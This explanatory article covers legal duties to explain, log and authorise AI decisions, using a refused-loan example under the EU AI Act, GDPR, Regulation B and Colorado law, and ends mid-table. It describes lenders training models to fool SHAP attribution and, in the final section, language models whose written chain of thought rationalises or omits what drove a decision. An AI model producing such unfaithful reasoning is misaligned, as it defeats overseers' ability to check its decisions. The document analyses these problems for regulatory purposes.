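# Legal duties for AI systems to explain, log and seek permission for their actions

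## What the duties to explain, log and ask permission are

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly cover what an AI system does in use, as well as how a company builds it. An explanation duty is a legal duty to tell someone why an AI system produced a decision or took an action. A logging duty is a duty to have an AI system's actions and their circumstances recorded automatically and kept. A permission duty is a duty to have a person authorise an action before an AI system carries it out. Legislators aim these duties mostly at consequential actions, meaning decisions or acts that seriously affect someone's rights, money, safety or opportunities, or are hard to undo. The duties share the aim of human control, which is the ability of identifiable people to learn of an action in time, judge it, and stop or change it. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contains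 some form of all three duties, but its permission duty is limited and much of the rest does not apply yet.

### A refused loan

Suppose a lender uses an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a goal by taking steps itself, such as sending messages, spending money or changing records. A woman applies online for a loan of 15,000 euros. The agent gathers her bank transactions and credit record, refuses the loan, emails her the refusal and closes the file, all within a few minutes at night. Her credit record includes an unpaid debt that belongs to someone else with the same name, but neither she nor anyone at the lender knows this.

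Under a permission duty, the agent would have to wait for a credit officer to approve a refusal before issuing it. An officer who opens the file may notice that the address on the debt is not the applicant's, but she may also miss it, particularly if she has two hundred refusals to review that morning. The duty protects the applicant, who will probably never hear of the request for permission.

Article 14 of the AI Act, reproduced in its current wording in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires companies to design certain systems so that people can oversee them, override their output and halt them. It does not generally require anyone to approve an output before it is used. The main exception is remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces, for example), where at least two people must normally confirm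 a match before anyone acts on it. Drafts such as the AI AGENT Act contain wider permission duties.

A logging duty applies while the agent is working. A useful log of that night would show which credit record the agent fetched and when, which software version was running, and who, if anyone, released the refusal. It would not have changed the outcome for the applicant. Under Article 12 of the AI Act, the log is meant to reveal risky situations and let the companies concerned monitor the system. Article 21 lets a public authority demand access to the log, but neither article entitles the applicant to see it.

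She can get an explanation after the decision. Article 86, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, entitles a person seriously affected by such a decision to a clear and meaningful explanation from the lender of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. If the lender tells her that an unpaid debt was decisive, she can reply that the debt is not hers, but if it tells her only that her overall profile fell short, she has nothing specific to dispute. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC likewise argues that people who cannot see why an algorithm refused them credit cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken refusal.

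Each duty is a poor substitute for the others. The applicant receives an explanation only after the refusal, when she may already have lost the flat or the car she wanted the money for. Without a log, the lender can only guess which record the agent relied on, so its explanation may be wrong even if everyone is honest. An officer's unrecorded approval is hard to prove to an authority a year later.

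### Who owes the duties, and to whom

The agent itself owes the applicant no legal duties, because law binds people and organisations. The AI Act defines each of its duty-holders as a natural or legal person, a public authority, an agency or another body, and software is none of these.

The provider is whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market under their own name. In the loan case, that is the software company that sells the lending agent. The deployer is whoever uses an AI system under their own authority in their work, here the lender. The user is the person who works with the system, such as the credit officer. The affected person is anyone on whom the decision or action falls, and is often not a user. Here that is the applicant, who may never see the software.

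The Act applies to the officer through her employer. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the competence, training and authority for it, and to support them. A lender that gives the job to a trainee with no power to reverse a refusal breaches this duty, whatever the trainee then does. In Osborne Clarke's text, Article 2 also covers providers and deployers outside the Union if people use the system's output inside it.

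Article 86 covers a decision that the deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of the system, and it is unclear how this applies when an agent acts alone. In the loan case, the agent refused the loan on its own, so nobody at the lender took a decision in the everyday sense. The sensible reading is that the agent's refusal counts as the lender's decision, since otherwise a lender could avoid the duty to explain by removing its staff from the process. A new law should state this explicitly.

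A deployer can also become a provider. Suppose the lender had instead licensed a general office assistant, and its own staff had set it up to score loan applications. Article 25 would then treat the lender as the provider, because it changed the system's purpose in a way that made the system high-risk. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which lawyers at the firm wrote and Microsoft promoted, gives a similar example from recruitment. A company whose recruiters use Microsoft's Copilot to translate or summarise CVs stays a deployer. If the same company builds an agent that scores and shortlists candidates, it may become a provider.

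The original vendor must then help the new provider with documentation, known failure modes and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Vendors have every reason to include that prohibition in their terms, and a lender that ignores it takes on a provider's duties with much less help in meeting them.

### From commands to the robot to duties on its makers

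The most famous rules for intelligent machines, from Isaac Asimov's short story "Runaround" (1942), are addressed to the machines themselves. Under them, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that first law, and it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the first two laws.

Asimov's first law does little to settle the loan case, because refusing the loan may harm the applicant, and so may granting it if she cannot repay. The law leaves the agent to work out which harm counts, and if the agent gets it wrong there is nobody to hold to account. Asimov probably never intended the laws as engineering instructions. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, pointed out in the university's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) that the plots of Asimov's stories depend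 on situations in which the laws fail.

Woods and Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University proposed replacements that year. Their first law applies to a human, who may not deploy a robot unless the whole working system of people and robot meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The other two laws still begin with "a robot must", but they read as specifications for designers. The robot must respond to people as their roles require, and it must have enough autonomy to protect itself while handing control smoothly to a human. The handover requirement comes closest to a permission duty, since a system that cannot hand over control smoothly cannot usefully wait for someone's answer.

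In *The New Laws of Robotics* (2020), the legal scholar Pasquale explicitly addresses his four laws to the people who build robots, not to the robots. Robotic systems and AI should complement professionals rather than replace them, should not counterfeit humanity, should not intensify zero-sum arms races, and must always indicate who created, controls and owns them. The fourth law matters most here because a duty to explain or log does little good if nobody can find who owes it. Pasquale also wanted the original creator to build in limits on how the code may evolve, including a record of what influenced it. This record resembles the "ethical black box", a flight recorder for robots. Responsibility would pass to anyone else who disabled those limits.

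The AI Act places its duties on the same kind of party. The duties themselves draw less on this tradition. None of Pasquale's four laws would require the lender to tell the applicant why it refused her. Only the first, which favors keeping professionals in their jobs, hints that an officer would have to agree.

### When the AI Act's duties apply

Most of the relevant duties cover only "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I. A system is also high-risk if Annex III lists its use, including uses in recruitment, education and credit scoring. A provider can exempt an Annex III system by documenting that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles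 people.

The lending agent profiles people, since it evaluates an applicant's finances automatically, so it stays in the category.

The original Act set deadlines of 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed both. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The table combines the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* with the amending regulation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reprints.

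| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; governance bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency under Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
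| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Last date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The amendment took machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must instead write matching requirements, including those on logs and human oversight, into the machinery regulation by 2 August 2028.

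The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not ready. When the Commission's proposal was new, Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, told Euronews (2025) that a biased AI model could lead to someone being refused a loan without their knowledge or consent. He was criticising the whole package, which also loosened limits on the use of data. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) cautions organisations against treating the amendment as a broad pause on AI regulation in Europe.

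The lender's duties to keep logs and arrange human oversight are law but do not apply until 2 December 2027. It is less clear when the duty to explain applies. That duty is in Article 86, in Chapter IX of the Act, and the amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rule that makes those systems high-risk, Article 6, is among the postponed provisions. The European Commission's timeline lists general-purpose models, prohibitions, transparency and AI literacy as the areas where enforcement began in August 2026, but not Article 86. A lender that refused a request for an explanation today would have a respectable argument, though a cautious lender would answer it.

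Even after December 2027, some lending agents will not be subject to the Act's high-risk duties. Article 111 exempts a high-risk system that was already on the market before that date, until its design changes significantly. Under a recital in the amending regulation, once one unit has been lawfully marketed before the date, the provider may keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. An agent that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore refuse loans for years with no logging duty under the Act. CMS describes the exemption as relief from the high-risk duties in Chapter III, but the wording of Article 111 is broader. It governs when "this Regulation shall apply" to operators of such systems, except for the prohibitions. On that reading, older systems are also exempt from Article 86.

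How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change. Companies update AI agents often, and replacing the underlying model with a newer one may change what the agent refuses to do more than any redesign of the software around it. If replacing the model counts, few agents will keep the exemption for long. A legislator who wants a logging duty to apply to existing systems should state in the law whether it counts, or set a final date for compliance, as the Act does for systems intended for public authorities.

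Some protections apply now. If the applicant deals directly with the agent, the transparency rules require that she be told she is dealing with an AI, though not why it refused her. Article 2 of the Act also leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, intact, so she already has any rights it gives refused applicants.

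## Writing the duty to explain

The refused loan applicant can already use Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A lender might give her a page on how its scoring works, a list of what counted against her, or the amount of debt she would have had to clear to get the loan. A statute that requires only "an explanation" lets the lender choose whichever of these is easiest to write or hardest to dispute.

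### Four things an explanation can contain

A system description explains how the system works in general: which data it uses, how it combines them, and where it is known to go wrong. Reasons are the factors that weighed most in one person's case. A counterfactual describes what would have changed the result. A role statement describes the AI system's part in the decision, for example whether it decided alone or gave an officer a recommendation.

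| Element | What the lender might write | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| System description | "We score income, missed payments and debt." | Regulator; people deciding whether to apply |
| Reasons | "Your missed payment and your debts of 20,000 euros counted most." | Applicant who wants to contest; court |
| Counterfactual | "With 5,000 euros less debt, you would have got the loan." | Applicant who wants to reapply |
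| Role statement | "Software refused your application. No employee reviewed it." | Court; applicant deciding whether to ask for a human review |

A regulator looks for faults that affect thousands of applicants. A single refusal letter rarely reveals such a fault, so the regulator needs the system description in far more detail than any applicant would read. A court usually has to decide whether one refusal was lawful, so it needs the reasons for that refusal and the evidence for them. It also needs the role statement to know whom to question and sometimes which law applies.

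The applicant has little use for the system description once the lender has refused her. She may want the reasons, the counterfactual or both, depending on whether she thinks the lender made a mistake.

### One refusal, three true explanations

Suppose the lending agent uses this formula, with income and debt in units of 10,000 euros:

score = 3 × income − 4 × missed payments − 2 × debt

An applicant needs a score of at least 5 to be approved. One applicant earns 40,000 euros, has one missed payment on record and owes 20,000 euros according to her credit file. Her score is 12 − 4 − 4 = 4, so the agent refuses her.

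| Change | New score | Can she still do it? |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 12 − 0 − 4 = 8 | No, unless the record is wrong |
| Debt of 15,000 euros | 12 − 4 − 3 = 5 | Yes, if she can find 5,000 euros |
| Income of 43,334 euros | 13 − 4 − 4 = 5 | Perhaps, with a raise or more hours |

Each of the three changes would reverse the refusal, so the lender can truthfully tell her any of them. A lender that wants few follow-up questions will mention the missed payment, because it sounds like her fault and she can do nothing about it. She could also reach 5 through a combination of changes, such as clearing 2,500 euros of debt and earning 1,667 euros more.

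Rounding can make a counterfactual false. An income of 43,300 euros gives a score of 4.99, so an applicant who raised their income to that figure on the lender's advice would be refused again.

Giving reasons raises the same problem. The missed payment and the debt each took 4 points off her score, so they tie. The lender might break the tie by comparing her with a typical successful applicant who earns 50,000 euros, has never missed a payment and owes 10,000. That person scores 13. Of the 9 points between them, the missed payment accounts for 4, income for 3 and debt for 2, so the missed payment is the main reason. But the lender might instead pick a successful applicant who earns 60,000 euros, has also missed one payment and owes 15,000. That person scores 11, and income accounts for 6 of the 7 points between them. Income is now the main reason, although neither the applicant nor the formula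 has changed. A duty to give the "principal reasons" therefore needs a fixed method of comparison, or at least one that the lender has to choose before it sees the case.

Suppose 5,000 of the 20,000 euros of debt in her credit file belongs to a stranger. The counterfactual about debt would be true but misleading, because she would read it as advice to repay 5,000 euros when she should dispute the entry. If the letter listed each debt with its source, she could spot the stranger's debt. Having it removed would bring her score to 5, and she would get the loan without repaying anything. A statute should therefore require the lender to give the recorded value behind each reason and its source.

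### Does the GDPR give a right to an explanation?

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and the text gave both sides some support. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it permits such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, Article 22(3) guarantees at least human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a chance to contest the decision. Only Recital 71 mentions an explanation, and recitals help courts interpret an EU regulation but create no duties on their own.

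Opponents of the right could also point to Articles 13 and 14, which use the same phrase, "logic involved", for information that companies must give people when obtaining their data. This is usually before there is any decision to explain, so on that reading the phrase could only mean a description of the system. The main argument for the right was practical. People can use Article 15 after a decision as well as before it, and they can hardly contest a company's refusal without knowing the reason for it.

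The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruled in favour of a right to an explanation. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency then told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data, and sent her information that suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court found that this did not explain her score. When she sought to enforce that decision, a court in Vienna appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose. His list included the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the scores the agency had produced under the same rule over a year, so that she could check the result.

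The Luxembourg court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither is a concise and intelligible explanation. The complexity of the system does not excuse the agency from explaining it. If the agency's real assessment differed from the one it sent her, it has to explain how it reached the real one.

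The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, one that states what produced the output. Checking whether an explanation is faithful is harder than drafting the requirement.

The judges were more permissive about counterfactuals. They said the national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This makes a counterfactual an acceptable explanation, perhaps a complete one, but it doesn't settle which counterfactual the company owes. In the loan example, a lender could argue that a counterfactual about the missed payment is enough.

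The ruling settled that the right exists under Article 15 and that it covers the individual result. The right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, although that category is broader than it sounds. Arthur Cox's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises the earlier *SCHUFA* judgment (2023) as holding that a credit agency's score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The lending agent that refuses an applicant overnight is clearly covered, but a decision may fall outside the rule if an officer really weighs the file before agreeing with the software.

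### What Article 86 of the AI Act adds

Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person takes part. Unlike Article 15(1)(h), it expressly requires an explanation of the AI system's role.

The other required content, the "main elements of the decision", is less clear. The phrase most naturally includes the reasons, since an applicant already knows she was refused. But a lender could describe the main elements as the amount, the date and the outcome, so a drafter who means reasons should write "reasons". The phrase also does not require a counterfactual.

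Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. After the 2025 ruling, a loan applicant refused by software alone will mostly rely on the GDPR, so Article 86 matters most when an officer takes part in the lender's decision.

Lenders will probably not have to give this explanation until 2 December 2027, when the high-risk rules start to apply to them, even though the 2026 amendment did not change the article's own start date.

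The duty also depends on the software being an "AI system". The text that Osborne Clarke reproduces defines this as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. If an analyst chose the weights 3, 4 and 2 by hand, the lender might argue that its software only does arithmetic and infers nothing. That argument is much weaker if the software learned the weights from past loans. The applicant cannot tell how the weights were set, and the method has no bearing on whether she deserves reasons. The GDPR avoids this dispute by covering automated processing of personal data in general.

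### Reasons for lenders, roles for Colorado

American lenders must explain credit refusals whatever technology they use. Regulation B, which implements the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and is already in force, requires a lender to give the specific, principal reasons for a refusal, at least if the applicant asks. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. "You scored 4 and needed 5" would therefore breach the duty even if true, while "your debts are too high for your income" might satisfy it. The rule does not require the lender to mention software or to say how much less debt would have been enough.

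The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, homes, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. A deployer must give notice before using the technology, though a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must send them a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it within 30 days, along with an explanation of their rights. They can request more information, including the system's name, version and developer and the types and sources of personal data it used.

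The act does not expressly entitle the applicant to the reasons for the refusal. She may ask for inaccurate data to be corrected and for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, must look at the available primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output. If the reviewer needs to know those factors to judge the refusal, the applicant also needs to know them to decide whether to ask for a review.

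The applicant's access to further information also depends on the developer. The lender, as deployer, has to pass on details about the system and its inputs only so far as the developer has supplied them. The act requires developers to give deployers the information reasonably necessary for these disclosures, but until the lender receives it, the applicant cannot get it from the lender.

State officials have tried to fill the gap with rules. According to National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026), the August draft required deployers to give the principal reasons "with specificity". MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* adds that a generic reference to "internal policies" would not have been enough. A deployer that could not accurately explain those reasons would have been in breach. The duty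 to explain would therefore also limit which models a lender could use, since it could not lawfully use one whose refusals it could not explain.

The interim draft of 6 October required more detail in rejection notices. According to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), a notice had to include any score or inference used and the data behind it, any factor that automatically disqualified the person, and, if her information was incomplete, what was missing. This is close to what the loan applicant needs to find the stranger's debt.

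Officials' authority to add so much is debatable. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that several provisions of the interim draft went beyond the statute. The act requires the attorney general to clarify the disclosures, and its list of possible subjects includes data categories and ways of describing the technology's role, but not reasons. The list is not exhaustive, though, and it is hard to describe a score's role without saying why the score was low. A legislature can avoid this dispute by explicitly requiring reasons in the act.

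The governor signed the act on 14 May 2026 (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*, 2026), and it covers decisions made from 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law adopted its rules on 19 November, and they become final 20 days after publication (National Law Review, *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). Under the adopted rules, a company that declines human review as commercially unreasonable must support that claim with specific evidence.

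Enforcement may start later because Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the act in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption to move for an injunction. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion.

Lenders in Colorado will have to follow both federal and state notice rules. The act lets a lender rely on its federal notice if that notice also meets the state requirements, and the lender may add a short statement that it used automated technology. A refused borrower should then receive reasons under federal law and a statement of the technology's role under state law. The Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that financial firms at the October hearing on the rules still worried about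 duplicate or conflicting notices. Regulation B does not cover job applicants, so the state rules on reasons matter much more to them.

| Law | Status in late November 2026 | Reasons | Counterfactual | Role statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Applies now | Which data the company used, and how | May be sufficient | Only that the decision was automated |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Enacted; probably bites from 2 December 2027 | "Main elements of the decision" | No | Yes |
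| Regulation B | Applies now | Yes, specific and principal | No | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Enacted; covers decisions from 1 January 2027, enforcement restricted | Not expressly in the act; required in the draft rules | No | Yes |

None of these laws clearly guarantees that the applicant will be told what she could change to get a different decision. A new statute that combined the federal requirement to give reasons with Colorado's role statement would be better than any single law in the table.

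### Trade secrets

Companies object that explanations give away valuable models, and the loan example shows how this can happen. Suppose the lender tells the applicant her score, the score she needed, and the exact changes in debt and income that would each have been enough. If cutting her debt by half a unit would have added the one point she lacked, the weight on debt must be 2. If a third of a unit more income would have done the same, the weight on income must be 3. The letter has then revealed two of the model's three weights. Telling her about the missed payment reveals less, because removing it would have taken her past the threshold, which shows only that it lowered her score by at least one point.

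Real lending models use many more factors, often combined in ways no simple formula captures, so a rival would need many letters. The lender can also round its counterfactuals up. "With 6,000 euros less debt, you would have got the loan" is true and useful to the applicant, but a rival can no longer calculate the exact weight from it.

The trade secret objection is weakest against a duty to give reasons. A lender that tells a woman her debts counted against her reveals little that its rivals do not know. Nor can the objection rest on protecting the formula, since the Court of Justice of the European Union has held that sending a complex formula would not satisfy the duty. If a company believes that the remaining information contains a trade secret, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court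 also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

In Colorado the company first decides for itself what counts as a trade secret. The act's disclosure section does not require it to reveal one, and if it withholds something, it only has to tell the consumer. The consumer then knows that information is missing, but nobody automatically checks whether it was secret. The European procedure is slower and makes more work for the authority, but it is still the better model because a company that has to show its secret to an official will hesitate before claiming one.

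### Gaming

Lenders also fear that applicants who know which factors count will change their answers without becoming better risks. How serious this is depends on the factor. An applicant who repays 5,000 euros of debt because the lender told her it would help has probably become a safer borrower, but one who moves the debt to her brother for a month is as risky as before. Secrecy does little to prevent this, since most people can guess that lenders dislike debt. A factor that an applicant can fake overnight is probably a poor measure of risk anyway, and checking debts over six months would work better.

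Fraud checks need different treatment, because a lender that tells a suspected impostor which mismatch exposed him helps him with his next attempt. The Colorado act accordingly excludes fraud-prevention activities from its consequential decisions, and it requires no explanation that would compromise a legally required fraud-prevention programme. But a lender could label its whole scoring agent a fraud tool, so an exemption should cover only the particular signal, and the lender should still have to explain the rest of the decision.

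### Model wording

The clause below requires a letter even if the applicant doesn't ask for one, because she is unlikely to ask if she doesn't know that software refused her. The deadline is 14 days, compared with 30 in Colorado, since a flat or a job may be gone within a month. A legislator can adjust the figures, but two provisions are worth keeping. Paragraph 2(b) requires recorded values and sources, which would have exposed the stranger's debt, and the ranking method in paragraph 3 stops a lender from choosing its comparison after the decision.

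> **1. Duty.** A deployer that uses an AI system to make, or help make, a consequential decision against a person must send that person a written explanation in plain language within 14 days. An action that the system takes by itself counts as the deployer's decision.
>
> **2. Content.** The deployer must state:
>
> (a) what it decided, what part the AI system played, and whether anyone with power to change the result examined the case before the decision took effect;
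>
> (b) the principal reasons for the result and, for each reason, the information about the person that it rests on, including the recorded value and source of that information;
>
> (c) for each principal factor that the person could still change, how large a change would have been enough by itself to alter the result or, if no single change would have been enough, a combination that would. The deployer may round a change up by no more than a quarter, and may not round it down;
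>
> (d) how the person can correct the information and ask for a review by someone with power to reverse the decision.
>
> **3. Reasons.** The deployer must state the reasons that in fact produced the result. It must rank them by a method that it has filed with the supervisory authority in advance and applies to every decision of the same kind. A reference to a score or an internal policy is not a reason. The system's complexity does not excuse a failure to give a reason.
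>
> **4. Supporting information.** The deployer must keep a full description of the system and give it to the supervisory authority or a court on demand. The provider must give the deployer all the information it needs to comply with this section.
>
> **5. Confidential items.** The deployer may withhold an item if disclosure would reveal a trade secret or help someone evade a fraud check. It must tell the person that it has withheld something and send the item to the supervisory authority within seven days. The authority must weigh the interests on both sides and decide how much the person may see.

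## Checking whether an explanation is true

Suppose the lender writes to the refused applicant: "Software refused your application. The main reason is your debts of 20,000 euros, which we took from your credit file." The letter gives a specific reason, a recorded value, its source and the software's role, so it meets much of the model clause. But if the software would have refused her because of her postcode even with no debts, the letter is false, and she has no way to notice.

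The law does not allow an explanation that misstates how a decision was made. The Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure "actually applied". The official interpretation of Regulation B, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) quotes, requires a lender's reasons to "relate only to those factors actually scored" and forbids the lender to omit a principal reason. Otherwise a lender could give an innocuous reason for a decision based on the applicant's race or sex. But someone has to check the stated reason against the system, which the applicant cannot do.

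A lender can also mislead an applicant without saying anything false. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional lender, Bob, who tells a refused applicant, Alice, that she would have got the loan with 10,000 euros more income and two more years of work. This is true, and when she reapplies two years later she gets the loan. But she would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob had said he preferred explanations that change the fewest facts, so by his own rule he should have given her this explanation, which changes only one.

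### How scoring software gets its reasons

A scoring model takes a fixed list of inputs and returns a number. Many modern ones combine hundreds of small decision trees, and nobody can tell by reading the trees why an applicant got a particular score. Lenders therefore use feature attribution, which divides the gap between the applicant's score and a comparison score among the inputs. A popular method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players who cooperated.

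If the model is a plain weighted sum, like the formula in the previous section, the division is easy. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) defines each factor's share as its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. The division is harder when factors interact. Suppose a model gives 12 points to a comparison applicant with no missed payments, little debt and a long-held job. A missed payment subtracts 3 points. Heavy debt alone subtracts nothing, and neither does a new job alone, but together they subtract 5. An applicant with all three problems scores 12 − 3 − 5 = 4, one point short of the 5 she needs.

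SHAP starts from the comparison applicant, changes her features one at a time to match the refused applicant's, and measures how far the score falls at each step. Whichever of the debt and the job it changes first has no effect, and the second lowers the score by 5 points. The missed payment lowers the score by 3 points regardless of the order. SHAP averages these effects over all six possible orders. The debt comes after the job in half of them, so the debt and the job get 2.5 points each.

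A simpler method starts from the refused applicant's file and resets one factor at a time to the comparison value. Resetting either the debt or the job alone raises her score from 4 to 9.

| Factor | SHAP | Resetting one factor |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 3 | 3 |
| Heavy debt | 2.5 | 5 |
| New job | 2.5 | 5 |
| Total | 8 | 13 |

The missed payment is the main reason under SHAP and the least important under resetting. Both results are correct. SHAP divides up the 8-point gap between her score and the comparison applicant's, while resetting measures how much fixing each factor alone would help her, so its figures need not add up to 8. A lender that would rather cite missed payments can choose SHAP and accurately describe that choice as standard practice.

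The choice of comparison applicant can change the main reason in these more complex models too. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of her available credit. Her late payments were the largest factor when she was compared with a broad sample of people who had just passed, but her use of credit was the largest when she was compared with people who had passed with payment histories more like hers. Regulation B's official interpretation lists comparisons with applicants near the passing score and with all applicants among the acceptable methods, so lenders can lawfully choose between them.

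Another choice is which values to substitute for a factor when the method removes it. Observational SHAP uses values typical of people who share the applicant's other features, while interventional SHAP ignores how the features are related. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that the observational version can credit a factor the model never uses because it correlates with one the model does use. A lender using that version could cite an applicant's postcode as a reason for refusing credit when the model considers only income. Regulation B's interpretation rules out giving a reason the model didn't consider.

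The interventional version also did better in a test on a loan-default model in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). Changing the factors it ranked highest cut applicants' predicted risk much more than changing those observational SHAP ranked highest. It is the better choice for a faithful explanation, but a dishonest lender can deceive it. It runs the model on combinations of factors that no real applicant has, such as a huge income with a student's credit history, and the lender can train the model to give innocuous results on exactly those combinations.

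### How much room the lender has

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six attribution methods on data about defendants, loan applicants, news articles and images. For a neural network that predicted reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced factor rankings that ran in opposite directions for some defendants. Disagreement tended to be stronger on the loan data, which had more factors to rank. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had encountered such disagreements at work. When practitioners were shown conflicting explanations, 86% of their answers either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. Four of the six methods need a model with smooth gradients, which tree-based credit models lack, so a lender using one of those models may have fewer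 methods to choose from.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argued that disagreement between explanations is harmless when colleagues are fixing a model, but not when a bank is explaining a refusal to an applicant. The bank wants a reason that nobody can contest, and it controls the method, the settings, the comparison data and the model. They found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a standard set of German credit data. Two models that agreed on 94% of their predictions about diabetes gave different attributions for the same patient. With another medical dataset, they could hardly tell the attributions of an accurate model from those of one trained on random labels. An explanation that convinces an applicant may therefore still be false, and her finding it convincing is very little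 evidence that it is true.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. This is probably right about rankings, as the table above shows, but an examiner can still reject a false reason when there are several true ones. Her postcode, for example, cannot be a reason under any ranking method if the score stays at 4 whatever postcode the examiner enters.

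The rules should determine how a lender chooses among true explanations, so the model clause requires the lender to file its ranking method in advance. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions and propose a checklist for reporting them. At a minimum, a lender's filing should name the method, the comparison group and the treatment of missing factors. It should also describe how the lender prepares its data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that changing how a model groups ages into bands can make age look less important under SHAP while barely changing how well the explanation matches the model's results.

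Later results on catching outright deception are more encouraging. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) recreated an attack in which a discriminatory model is built so that SHAP and a similar method, LIME, rate the discriminatory factor as unimportant. A new test, AXE, always scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones. However, the experimenters had built the deception themselves and knew what to look for. The result is also little evidence about a lender that merely picks the most convenient of several accurate explanations.

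### A language model's written reasoning

The lending agent may rely on a language model, which can write out its reasoning before it acts. It might write that the applicant's debts are high for her income and that it will therefore refuse the loan. This looks like a ready-made explanation, and a lender may be tempted to copy it into the letter.

A language model produces text a fragment at a time, running a very large calculation for each one on the application, the model's instructions and the text it has already written. The written reasoning, usually called a chain of thought, is a result of these calculations and an input to later ones, so it can influence the decision. But the whole application, including the postcode, is also an input, and the written reasoning is not guaranteed to mention everything that affected the decision.

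*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways the text can fail to match the calculation, each of which needs its own test.

| Problem | In the loan case | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | The calculation has settled on refusal before the text gives a reason | Add a cue that changes the answer and see whether the text mentions it |
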